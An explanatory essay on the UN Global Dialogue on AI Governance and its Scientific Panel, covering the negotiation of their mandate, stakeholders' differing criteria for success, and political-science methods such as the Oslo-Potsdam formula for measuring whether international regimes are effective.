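# How to judge whether international forums on AI governance succeed

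## The UN forums on AI and what they were asked to do

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. All 193 UN member states may attend. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly resolution that set up the Global Dialogue also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI and report to each session of the Dialogue.

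Organisers of two-day meetings like this one publish the attendance and call the meeting a success. After Geneva, the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue reported over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, called the meeting a "milestone" and put the turnout higher, at over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. Neither figure helps much in judging whether the meeting succeeded. That assessment should start with the mandate, because a forum can fail at the task its members gave it, or complete that task and leave the larger problem unchanged, and the two cases need different remedies.

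### How the Dialogue and the Panel came about

The proposal came from an expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened its 39 members from 33 countries in October 2023 for twelve months, according to the United Nations. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, compared seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. The first two of the report's seven recommendations were an international scientific panel and a policy dialogue open to every state.

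The members had in mind a somewhat more ambitious dialogue than the one governments later created. It would have met twice a year, perhaps with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. Participants would have voluntarily shared AI incidents serious enough to strain or overwhelm state agencies. The panel would have issued an annual survey and additional reports when new risks emerged. The members also considered recommending an international agency for AI but decided against it for the time being.

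In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation attached to a larger agreement called the Pact for the Future. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reproduces the relevant paragraphs in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. In them, governments promised to establish the panel and start the dialogue, but left nearly everything else, including size, procedure and products, to a separate negotiation.

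Costa Rica and Spain led that negotiation as co-facilitators, the diplomats who draft a text and look for wording that everyone can accept. Consultations began in January 2025, by the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, and the first draft appeared on 19 March. Four revisions followed by mid-July, and across them the question of what the Dialogue should produce kept changing its answer:

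- In the March draft, summarised in CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (CADE is a civil-society project on digital policy), the only product was a summary by the chairs.
- In May the co-facilitators proposed far more. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt, and a new "Plenary on AI" that would meet twice a year.
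- Both had gone from the UN General Assembly's draft of 4 June, which offered "a substantive chapter on AI governance" in a later review of the Compact.
- The UN General Assembly's draft of 24 June provided for "a Resolution on AI governance to be adopted" before that review.
- In the UN General Assembly's draft of 17 July this had become "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration".

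The final wording is softer again. The co-chairs of the 2027 session are to hold "consultations" on "common understandings". Unlike a declaration or a resolution, a common understanding is not a recognised kind of document and could take almost any form.

The drafts do not show which governments objected to a declaration, but groups outside government also resisted a negotiated text. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) supported non-binding outcomes so that participants could exchange practices without "becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text". Global Partners Digital, an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, worried instead that states would shut everyone else out. Its *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) urged that the Dialogue "stay away from purely state negotiated outcomes".

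The same article reported that the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, could not support the June draft and wanted more help for poorer states in shaping their own AI policies. The next draft, a week later, had much longer text on capacity-building, meaning training, computing power and expertise for countries that lack them, and added open-source AI as a theme. These changes were plausibly made to win the bloc's agreement. The General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* reports that at the launch meeting in New York on 25 September, Guterres spoke of a space where governments, industry and civil society could "advance common solutions together".

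### What the resolution provides

Paragraph 4 of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) sets out the core of the mandate. It establishes the Global Dialogue as a place where participants talk about working together across borders, exchange lessons from what they have tried, and hold transparent discussions of AI governance that are open to all. Governments did not ask the Dialogue to negotiate, adopt or monitor anything. The stated aim is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to close digital divides between and within countries.

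Seven themes follow:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, especially in developing countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparent AI systems that people oversee and answer for
- open-source AI, including the software, data and models that developers share freely

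Safety is one of seven themes, and for the Geneva meeting the organisers grouped it with the compatibility of governance approaches in a single discussion cluster.

The Dialogue meets once a year "for up to two days", alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Each session consists of a plenary with a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Scientific Panel's report, and thematic discussions. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary, the only document the resolution calls for from each session. If two eight-hour days were divided equally among 163 delegations, each would have less than six minutes, with no time left for the scientists, the companies or any reply.

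The Scientific Panel has tighter rules. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may be a UN employee, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their main product is an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may set out what is known about a danger and what different responses would probably do, but they may not tell governments which response to choose. They synthesise existing research rather than conduct their own. The resolution does not entitle them to examine an AI system or demand data from a company, so what they know about unreleased models depends on what developers choose to disclose.

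Governments recorded in the preamble that the work of both bodies is "limited to the non-military domain". The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* covers military AI and excludes civilian AI. However, a company may sell the same general-purpose model to offices and to an army, and Global Partners Digital warned during the negotiations that the limit could leave out many such dual-use systems.

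The two bodies' funding and future are both uncertain. The Secretary-General has to support them "within existing resources and mandates" and with voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, pointed out that the UN's digital office, which helps to run the Dialogue, had few secured posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. The General Assembly "may" decide whether the two bodies continue when it reviews the Compact during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

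The resolution sets no targets, does not require states to report what they have done, and has no procedure for checking or penalising anyone. Companies can attend without taking on any obligation. The United Nations states that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum" and calls ending with a summary "a deliberate design that allows every country to participate on equal footing". That argument has some merit, because line-by-line negotiation favours countries that can send lawyers and technical staff. But *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaigners by Global Partners Digital, observes that the lack of negotiation reduces the summary's political weight.

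### Consensus, summaries and binding law

A body adopts a text by *consensus* when no participant formally objects, even if some governments dislike it. The General Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote. That same morning, it also took up a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States called for a vote on that text and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. The Assembly can always hold a vote when consensus fails, but in a body whose rules require consensus, a single state can block any decision.

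A *negotiated text* has wording that delegations have bargained over and accepted, so critics can later quote it back to any government that agreed to it. A *co-chairs' summary* is a report by the people who ran the meeting. Member states have not negotiated it, and it does not bind them. If the co-chairs write that many speakers supported a measure, that does not mean any particular government has accepted it. The United Nations states that the points of convergence in the Geneva summary are the "Co-Chairs' own observations".

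A treaty is *binding*, meaning it creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, but much of what governments negotiate is *voluntary*. For example, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and a state that ignores it breaks no law. General Assembly resolutions are mostly voluntary too. The Assembly can organise the UN's own affairs, so resolution 79/325 was enough to create the Dialogue and the Panel, but the Assembly could not have used it to oblige a state or a company to test a model before release. Even a binding treaty may not be enforced, since it can impose a duty without providing any way to find out who neglects it.

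### The other forums

Several other groups of governments were already discussing AI when the Global Dialogue began, and they differ from it in membership and powers. The AI summits, held outside the UN at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), bring together states and companies invited by the host and end in voluntary declarations and pledges. The G7 is a group of seven wealthy democracies whose leaders issue joint statements. The host can also include other countries, and at the 2026 summit France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, produces AI principles and policy research that have influence but no legal force. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the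 European Union, has gone furthest in law with its convention on AI, a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. Mishra and Manger contrast the legal grounding the convention gives to human rights with what a largely non-binding UN resolution can offer.

China, home to several leading AI developers, does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Council of Europe. It has a seat at the Global Dialogue, as do the United States and the 118 countries that the advisory body found were in none of the earlier initiatives. Despite this wider membership, UN officials said before the Geneva meeting that they meant it to complement existing efforts rather than centralise them, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The same article quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, describing the meeting as a "dialogue of dialogues".

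### Where catastrophic risk stands in the mandate

*Catastrophic risk* means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, for example from biological weapons built with AI's help or from humans losing control over AI systems. The phrase does not appear in resolution 79/325. The closest language is the theme of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and the Scientific Panel's task of assessing "opportunities, risks and impacts". Delegates may raise catastrophic risk under either heading but are not required to.

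The members of the UN AI Advisory Body, which proposed the panel and the dialogue, considered catastrophic risk but mostly set it aside to concentrate on the near term. In their consultations they met people who feared human extinction and others who expected boundless benefits, and they wrote that they did not know which future was more likely. They added that if the risks became more acute, AI might need institutions with more resources and authority, able to monitor, verify and enforce. Governments took up the panel and the dialogue in 2025 and gave neither of them any of those functions. A session can therefore fulfil its mandate, with an open discussion, a scientific report and a published summary, without any government stating a view on catastrophic risk.

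## What governments, companies and campaigners say would count as success

Before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, its co-chairs asked contributors what outcomes would make it a success. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, who represent El Salvador and Estonia at the UN, invited proposals on its themes and structure in a letter of 18 March 2026, according to the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The question about success was the first substantive one on the form. Many answers went well beyond the Dialogue's mandate. Contributors wanted governments to prohibit certain uses of AI, pay for research centres in poorer countries or report on how well they enforce their own laws.

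The answers are more useful as a list of possible standards than as a measure of how common each one is, because contributors chose whether to reply. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. The form allowed 300 words per answer, enough to name an outcome but rarely enough to explain how a two-day meeting would reach it. Most contributors also asked for things they were already promoting.

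None of the answers discussed below came from a government or from a group concerned mainly with extreme risks. Some may still have submitted answers; the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website has a page for all the written submissions. The 2025 negotiations, in which developing countries pressed for capacity-building, give some indication of what governments would count as success. One intergovernmental organisation, the OECD, did answer, but its input (OECD, 2026) carries a disclaimer that the views are its authors' own and not necessarily those of the organisation or its members.

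### Who takes part

Almost everyone thought success depended partly on who took part, but they disagreed about who was missing. CCIA, a Washington trade association for technology companies, wanted industry to take part as an equal of governments, so that people who build and sell AI systems could tell officials which policies work in practice. It also thought small businesses had too little say.

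The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), a collective of civil-society organisations from richer and poorer countries, asked that participants from outside government get at least half of session time. If government delegations split their time equally, this would cut each one's share from just under six minutes to just under three.

Other campaigners objected to treating everyone outside government as one group. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) pointed out that civil-society groups do not have the same power or access as other "non-state stakeholders", and asked the organisers to explain how they choose speakers. On that view, giving industry an equal footing would probably add to the advantage large companies already have.

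Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a group that wants the public to have more say over data and AI, proposed a "Citizens' Track" in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Geneva meeting would identify questions that need wider public debate, citizens' assemblies around the world would discuss them, and their conclusions would go to the 2027 session.

Demands about participation are the easiest to check, since an observer needs to know little more than who spoke and for how long. However, a meeting could satisfy all of these demands without changing how companies develop AI.

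### What governments recognise

The campaign groups' most common demand was for red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states agree never to allow. The Global South Alliance wanted agreed definitions of them. The Global Digital Rights Coalition wanted the Dialogue to recommend prohibiting practices that break international human rights law. In Global Partners Digital's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026), six organisations put red lines first among three priorities, ahead of standards for human oversight and rules on due diligence, meaning a company's checks on whether its products may harm people's rights. Their examples of harmful applications included mass surveillance and discriminatory automated decisions.

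The three submissions are not entirely independent, though. Global Partners Digital, Paradigm Initiative and the Media Foundation for West Africa signed the joint submission and also belong to the Global Digital Rights Coalition. The coalition's submission and the Global South Alliance's share several sentences almost word for word, including their criticism of the AI summits. A fairly large network supports the demand, but counting the submissions separately overstates its size.

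It is also unclear who would adopt these red lines. States would have to agree on the definitions for them to be "agreed", and a co-chairs' summary cannot establish that they have. A recommendation is more feasible, but the co-chairs could report only that some participants had made one. The groups also set no deadline for agreement, unlike the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 open appeal.

In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition that campaigns on behalf of the global South, asked for consensus on "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle from environmental law, all countries share a duty to act, but those that did more to cause a problem, or have more means to solve it, have a greater duty. The coalition argues that the principle should apply to AI because the digital economy has taken data, labour and natural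 resources from poorer countries, which have borne most of the long-term burden. It also wanted international public finance for a "CERN for AI", a network of research centres with a central hub, named after the European physics laboratory.

The OECD aimed more modestly for a shared understanding of basic terms such as "AI system" and "AI incident". This matters because two countries cannot compare their incident reports if they count different events. The OECD recommended its own definitions, and most of the databases and frameworks it listed were also its own. Its definitions may still be the best available, since many national and regional rules already reflect its definition of an AI system.

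The *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that works on emerging technologies, proposed a shared statement of the problem. CFG thought all seven of the Dialogue's themes came down to one issue: people are handing decisions to systems that are opaque, unaccountable and hard to reverse, and nobody is governing the transfer. Such a statement could cover both a welfare office that relies on a faulty algorithm and a much more capable system that its developers cannot control. That breadth might help governments agree on it, but they could then sign without accepting that any particular danger is real.

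Several contributors wanted the Dialogue to pay less attention to catastrophic risk. The Global Digital Rights Coalition and the Global South Alliance both asked it to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety" and start from harms that people already experience, such as exploitative data work, rather than "hypothetical future risks". The alliance still chose safe, secure and trustworthy AI as one of its four priorities, taking trustworthiness to include democratic oversight as well as technical reliability.

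In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, the AI ethics scholar Joanna Bryson wanted "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". She sees AI as an artefact and usually a product, so she thinks the companies behind it should exercise due diligence and carry legal liability, and governments should invest enough in regulators. Her objection to treating AI itself as the threat would not obviously rule out a warning about people who use AI to build weapons, since such a warning fits her emphasis on human responsibility.

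### What governments and companies promise

Contributors disagreed most sharply about binding rules. The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted the Dialogue to reject voluntary safety commitments, which it said had failed, and to acknowledge the need for binding standards of public accountability. It cited rapidly growing evidence of harm from the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review that grew out of the AI summits. It also wanted an independent mechanism for compulsory risk assessments of high-risk systems before release, and for audits once they are in use. Development would start from precaution, so uncertainty about a serious harm would be a reason for restraint.

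CCIA, by contrast, wanted a platform for exchanging evidence "without seeking to establish binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes". It accepted national regulation that was proportionate to risk and drew on voluntary international standards, but it opposed requirements to disclose source code. Its main complaint was that differing national laws raise costs, especially for small firms. This is a real problem, and the OECD made the same point about compliance costs. But a common binding rule would also reduce the differences between countries, so the complaint does not by itself favour voluntary standards.

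CFG was closer to the campaigners here. It thought developers of the most advanced models should have to submit data on what their systems can do and how independently they act, much as companies file financial reports. The Dialogue cannot require this, but a government could pass a law requiring it, or a company could submit the data voluntarily.

Three of the campaign groups also wanted moratoria, meaning temporary halts on high-risk AI systems until adequate safeguards exist. All three cited the same 2021 report by the UN human rights office, so the idea was not new to governments. The Global South Alliance asked only for a shared understanding of how to put moratoria into practice, which a discussion might at least begin to develop. The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted the Dialogue to endorse the call for immediate moratoria.

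Davies suggested that the Dialogue give regional or thematic coalitions room to develop voluntary commitments and try to outdo one another. For example, ten governments could announce a moratorium in Geneva without the other delegations' consent. Such an announcement would fit the mandate much better than a universal pledge, though the states with the least to give up would probably join first.

### What follow-up they set up

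CFG had the most specific plan. It wanted the co-chairs' summary to commit to three mechanisms before the New York session in May 2027:

- an intergovernmental expert group to develop common methods for auditing AI
- a reporting line into the UN's human rights office, its labour agency (the ILO) and UNESCO
- a public registry of national findings on the "autonomy gap", the difference between how much independence the law allows an AI system and how much it has in use

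This plan is easy to test because the registry should exist by May 2027, but a co-chairs' summary cannot commit governments to joining or funding an expert group. The autonomy gap is also CFG's own method, which it has so far applied to European Union laws, and other governments may not want to be measured by it. The same submission also proposes a public list of every commitment made at the Dialogue, with quarterly updates on each, which is simpler and avoids that difficulty.

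CCIA also wanted someone to check progress before the New York meeting, but it meant progress in the adoption of AI. If twice as many hospitals used AI by May 2027, CCIA could count that as a success. A campaigner for moratoria would first ask whether the systems were safe and whether patients could challenge the systems' decisions.

Other contributors preferred to use existing bodies. The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, wanted explicit recommendations on how existing UN processes could carry the work forward. The Global Digital Rights Coalition proposed using that forum's December 2026 meeting, about halfway between the Dialogues in Geneva and New York, to evaluate the first Dialogue. The Global South Alliance's priority was to track money for AI capacity-building and draw up a plan that countries could carry out at home.

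Continuity is a practical difficulty for all of these plans, because the two diplomats who asked for the proposals will not run the next session. The President of the General Assembly appointed new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations. CFG had recommended a permanent secretariat with technical expertise instead of a rotating chair.

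### Two fuller sets of criteria

*What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published a month before the 2025 Paris meeting, lists three outcomes that would count as success: a secure future for the summit series, senior participation from both the United States and China, and progress on earlier promises. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote it as researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the risks of advanced AI, but the views are their own.

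Securing the future of the series meant agreeing on a clear scope, a regular schedule and a transparent way to choose hosts. Continuing to meet, as the summits did in New Delhi in 2026, is a weak test of success because a forum can meet for years without achieving much. The authors considered the participation of the two leading AI powers essential and warned that without them the series could become "a largely empty exercise". China had signed the declaration at Bletchley but not the one at Seoul. The authors also wanted public updates on earlier promises, covering companies' safety frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of government institutes that test AI models. They thought locking in existing promises might matter more than winning stronger ones, because asking for too much too quickly could drive participants away.

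Only part of this test applies to the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly has already decided how often the Dialogue meets, and the first session, in Geneva, had no earlier Dialogue promises to review. American and Chinese participation is still a relevant criterion, but Dennis and colleagues thought the UN was poorly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers. They expected it to bring China together with other countries to hold discussions and set norms.

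The other set of criteria was written for the Dialogue itself, at New York University's Center on International Cooperation and with funding from Norway. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposed a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single document with six annexes, one for each outcome they wanted:

- a common framework for testing the most advanced models, with shared risk categories and rules on disclosure
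- a declaration on the integrity of information, covering synthetic media and elections
- a framework for wider access to computing power, data and skills
- minimum standards for governments' own use of AI
- a mechanism to make national rules compatible
- a paper on options for coordinating the many bodies that work on AI

They expected the first meeting, in Geneva, to settle only the structure of the Roadmap, including the six topics, who does what and the next steps. They left the contents for governments to negotiate later, because many small delegations could not have handled a negotiation after six months' preparation. They also saw an advantage in having nothing to negotiate, since delegates could speak more candidly and explore trade-offs instead of reading out prepared positions.

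This is a fairer standard for a first meeting than a finished agreement, but the timetable for the later stages looks optimistic. The plan allows 24 months: six for consultation, twelve for developing the content and six for drafting and negotiation. Counting from the plan's publication in January 2026, the New York meeting falls in the middle stage and the final text arrives around January 2028. By then the General Assembly may already be deciding whether the Dialogue should continue. The Roadmap also needs a mandate to negotiate, which governments declined to give in 2025. The plan seems unclear about how binding the Roadmap would be. It describes the declaration on information as setting enforceable expectations, but a minimum version of the Roadmap would contain no binding obligations.

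### Which demands fit together

The table groups the main demands by the kind of result each contributor wanted. Dennis and colleagues wrote about Paris, and the others wrote about the Global Dialogue.

| Contributor | Who took part | What was recognised | What was promised | What follow-up was set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South Alliance | Non-state speakers chosen openly | Agreed red lines | A shared approach to moratoria | Tracking of finance; a capacity-building plan |
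| Global Digital Rights Coalition | Half of session time for non-governmental participants | Recommended red lines; human rights as a standing item | Standards for moratoria | Working groups between sessions |
| Global Digital Justice Forum | Financial help for underrepresented communities | Differentiated responsibilities; precaution | Binding standards; public finance for research | Monitoring by human rights bodies |
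| CCIA | Industry on an equal footing | The value of voluntary standards | Nothing binding or negotiated | Collected best practices; a check on AI adoption |
| OECD | Wide participation, including bodies outside the UN | Shared definitions | No specific promise | Links to existing initiatives |
| CFG | A permanent civil-society track | A shared statement of the problem | Data from advanced developers | Expert group, reporting line and registry by May 2027 |
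| Davies | A citizens' track | Public concerns about AI | Voluntary pledges by coalitions | Citizens' assemblies; affected people in reviews |
| Bryson | Help with travel; remote access | Human accountability; AI itself not an existential threat | Investment in regulators | No specific mechanism |
| Dennis and colleagues | Senior US and Chinese figures | A clear scope for the series | New targets; more companies signing | Regular schedule; progress reports |
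| Camelli and de Mooij | Balance between regions and sectors | Structure of a Roadmap | A negotiated text, after Geneva | A 24-month process; a small secretariat |

Many of these outcomes are compatible. The organisers could publish how they choose speakers, use common definitions, keep a list of voluntary promises by governments and companies, and review it before the New York meeting. No state would have to accept a negotiated text, so CCIA would have little reason to object. Campaigners could hold governments to the promises on the list. The OECD's definitions would make the list more useful, because a promise to report AI incidents means little until people agree on what an incident is.

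Broad participation and the presence of the great powers are also compatible in principle, since any member state may attend. Setting an agenda that serves both aims is harder. Dennis and colleagues thought in early 2025 that keeping the United States involved would probably mean putting security at the centre. The Global Digital Rights Coalition wanted a standing item on human rights and gender equality and less emphasis on AI safety. A two-day meeting could cover some of both, but neither in much depth.

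No wording on binding rules could satisfy everyone. A summary that dismissed voluntary commitments would meet the Global Digital Justice Forum's test but fail CCIA's, and a summary that relied on them would meet only CCIA's. CCIA's position also rules out the negotiated Roadmap that Camelli and de Mooij wanted, even though their plan gave companies an active part in preparing it. Similarly, if governments declared that AI itself might threaten human survival, people who fear that outcome would consider the declaration progress, but Bryson would consider it a failure.

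The Global Digital Justice Forum suggested handling such disputes by having the co-chairs' summary record, under each theme, where participants disagreed as well as where they agreed. This would require no new powers. Readers could then find both positions on binding rules in the summary, and neither side could claim that the Dialogue had endorsed its own.

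## How to measure whether an international forum works

The results that contributors wanted from Geneva depend on different people. The organisers could give civil society half of the session time on their own authority. Only companies could hand over data about their most advanced models, and this would make people safer only if regulators used the data well. Political scientists who study international organisations sort such results into output, outcome and impact.

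### Output, outcome and impact

*Output* is what a forum agrees on paper, such as a declaration or a set of standards. *Outcome* is how behaviour changes as a result, and *impact* is how much the problem shrinks. Suppose a forum recommends that outside experts test the most advanced AI models before release. The recommendation is an output. If developers who would otherwise have refused allow the tests, that is an outcome. There is an impact only if the testers find dangerous flaws, the developers fix them, and fewer people are harmed.

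A forum can produce an excellent text and have no impact. Developers may ignore the recommendation, or they may accept testers but give them too little time to find anything serious. The tests may also work well, but a new company that never joined the scheme may release a dangerous model.

Some political scientists, including Squatrito and Lundgren, nevertheless prefer to judge international organisations by their output. Anyone can read a declaration the day after a meeting, and it seems unfair to mark down an organisation because a government later broke its word. However, judging a forum only by its texts gives it an incentive to produce more of them.

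Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, assessed regimes by cuts in pollution, rather than by the existence of rules or the final effect on the environment. (A *regime* is a set of international rules on one subject, together with the bodies that run them.) Rules alone are a weak measure because they "may prove ineffective or simply be neglected". The final effect is hard to measure because environmental data are often poor and damaged lakes and forests can take decades to recover. Cuts in pollution follow fairly directly from the rules and have a known connection to the damage.

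Behaviour is probably the best thing to measure for AI too, especially for catastrophic risks. Ten years without an AI-aided biological attack might mean that precautions worked, that nobody tried, or that everyone was lucky. An observer can find out much sooner whether developers are testing their models for this danger.

### The mandate and the problem

The Global Dialogue is almost certain to fulfil its mandate, which asks for little more than a discussion and a summary. Judging it by whether it solves the problem of making advanced AI safe would almost certainly lead to a verdict of failure, since no two-day meeting will do that. It would also mean blaming the co-chairs for not securing promises that governments never authorised them to seek.

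The first standard is unreliable because the members write the mandate themselves. Helm and Sprinz pointed out that governments choose a treaty's target, so reaching a badly chosen one is little evidence that the treaty works. Broad goals are not much better. In the UN climate convention, states agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Nearly everyone could accept such vague wording, but it leaves no clear way to tell whether the states have succeeded.

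The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal separated two other questions: whether a regime matters, and whether it has solved the problem. *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) restates them. Completing the mandate does not settle either question. A forum that persuades three reluctant developers to accept outside testing, while twenty others still refuse, has made a difference without solving the problem.

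### The Oslo-Potsdam formula

Helm and Sprinz put Underdal's two questions into a single score, now called the Oslo-Potsdam solution:

effectiveness = (actual result − baseline) ÷ (best possible result − baseline)

The baseline is what would have happened without the regime. A score of 0 means the regime changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything a perfect regime could have.

They tried the formula on European agreements about acid rain. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its parties to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% between 1980 and 1993. Emissions across 25 countries fell by 49% over that period. But countries also had cleaner technology and more environmental awareness, and the economies of Eastern Europe had collapsed, so a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the whole fall to international cooperation.

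To estimate the baseline, research teams in ten countries interviewed officials, campaigners and academics. They put the same questions to one expert with long experience of the agreements, and averaged the answers where they differed. They estimated that emissions would have fallen by 41% without the regime. A perfect regime would have cut them by 62%. The actual regime gained 8 percentage points out of a possible 21, for a score of 0.39 (the published percentages are rounded).

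The results for single countries show why a forum can't be judged only by whether the problem got better or worse. Portugal's emissions rose by 13%, yet it scored 0.59 because the experts had expected a rise of 20%. Germany cut its emissions by 58% but scored only 0.33, because it would have cut them by 54% regardless.

The best possible result is also an estimate. In Helm and Sprinz's model, each country without a regime cuts pollution until a further cut would cost more than the damage it prevents at home. In the ideal case, each country also counts the damage prevented elsewhere, so it cuts further. Helm and Sprinz had no reliable figures for that damage and had to assume how quickly it grows with pollution. When they assumed that it grows linearly rather than ever faster, the ideal cut rose from 62% to 76% and the score fell to 0.24, even though the countries' behaviour was the same.

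In a hypothetical example, 20% of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, allow outside testing before release in the period before a forum meets. Three years later, 60% do. Experts agree that 90% is the best achievable share, because full testing would not be worth its cost for a few of the smaller developers. The score depends on a guess about what share would have allowed testing without the forum.

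| What would have happened without the forum (invented) | Baseline | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 40 ÷ 70 | 0.57 |
| Business customers would have demanded some testing | 40% | 20 ÷ 50 | 0.40 |
| National laws would have required most of it | 55% | 5 ÷ 35 | 0.14 |
| Exactly the same increase | 60% | 0 ÷ 30 | 0 |
| Stricter national laws, which governments put off because of the forum | 70% | −10 ÷ 20 | −0.50 |

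Helm and Sprinz designed the score to run from 0 to 1, but it can be negative if a forum did harm. An official who wants to praise this forum will prefer the first row, and a critic can choose the fourth while accepting the same observed facts.

Errors matter more when there is little room for improvement. An error of one percentage point in the actual result moves the score by about 0.014 when the baseline is 20%, and by 0.05 when it is 70%. Helm and Sprinz published a sensitivity figure of this kind beside each score. Hovi and colleagues later suggested collecting a range of expert guesses about the baseline, which seems essential for AI. In the example, an honest report would give the score as a range from 0.14 to 0.40 and explain which assumption produces each end.

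The percentage of developers is also a flawed measure, because it counts a minor company the same as the market leader and a one-day inspection the same as a month of thorough testing. If the developer with the most dangerous model is among the 40% that refuse, the forum may have had very little impact.

### Young's criticism and the reply

Oran Young, a leading scholar of environmental agreements, criticised the method in *Inferences and Indices* (2001), mainly for its baseline. Helm and Sprinz had modelled the baseline as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no country can do better by changing only its own policy. Young pointed out that there may be several such equilibria, with no way to tell which would have occurred. He also thought the model exaggerated what regimes achieve, because it ruled out any cooperation without a regime. He found it far-fetched to suppose that such a model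 captures population growth, economic change and new technology.

Young called the best possible result an "essentially contested concept". Economists would stop cutting pollution when further cuts cost more than they are worth, while an ecologist might insist on keeping pollution below the level that damages forests. The formula also covers only one problem at a time, so a regime could score well and still do more harm than good overall, through side effects or an unfair division of the costs.

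He also objects that the formula captures visible behaviour but misses learning, a problem that especially affects a forum that only holds discussions. If officials from ten countries came home from Geneva with a much better understanding of how AI systems can fail, the forum would still score 0 until one of those countries acted differently.

Hovi and colleagues agreed with Young that a model may have several equilibria and that nobody can include every relevant cause. But the experts who estimated the acid-rain baseline knew how much countries were already cooperating, so the published scores were not based on a world without cooperation. Hovi and colleagues also complained that Young had offered nothing better.

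Their best argument is that even if an estimate of the baseline is wrong, it may still show correctly whether a change in the rules helped, as long as the error is about the same before and after the change. This is a fair defence of using the method to compare two sessions of the same forum. It gives little support for using the method to judge a single meeting, because there is no second estimate to cancel out the error.

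Young remained unconvinced in *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003), where he praised the concept but rejected the idea that a faulty measure must be better than none. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal answered in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003) that their method was imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. The usual alternatives, such as tracing how a government reached a decision, can show that a regime made a difference but not whether it solved the problem, because they have no standard for a good solution.

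Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, later argued that the method does not deal adequately with time. This is a problem for AI because the best achievable testing regime for this year's models may be inadequate for next year's. On balance, the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a way to calculate exact scores. Anyone who calls a forum effective should be able to state and defend a baseline and a best possible result.

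### Why perfect compliance can mean very little

Governments keep most of the promises they make in treaties. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars concluded from this that punishment was largely unnecessary. They thought states usually broke treaties because of unclear wording, a lack of money or staff, or events beyond a government's control. They recommended technical help, better ways to settle disputes, and more transparency.

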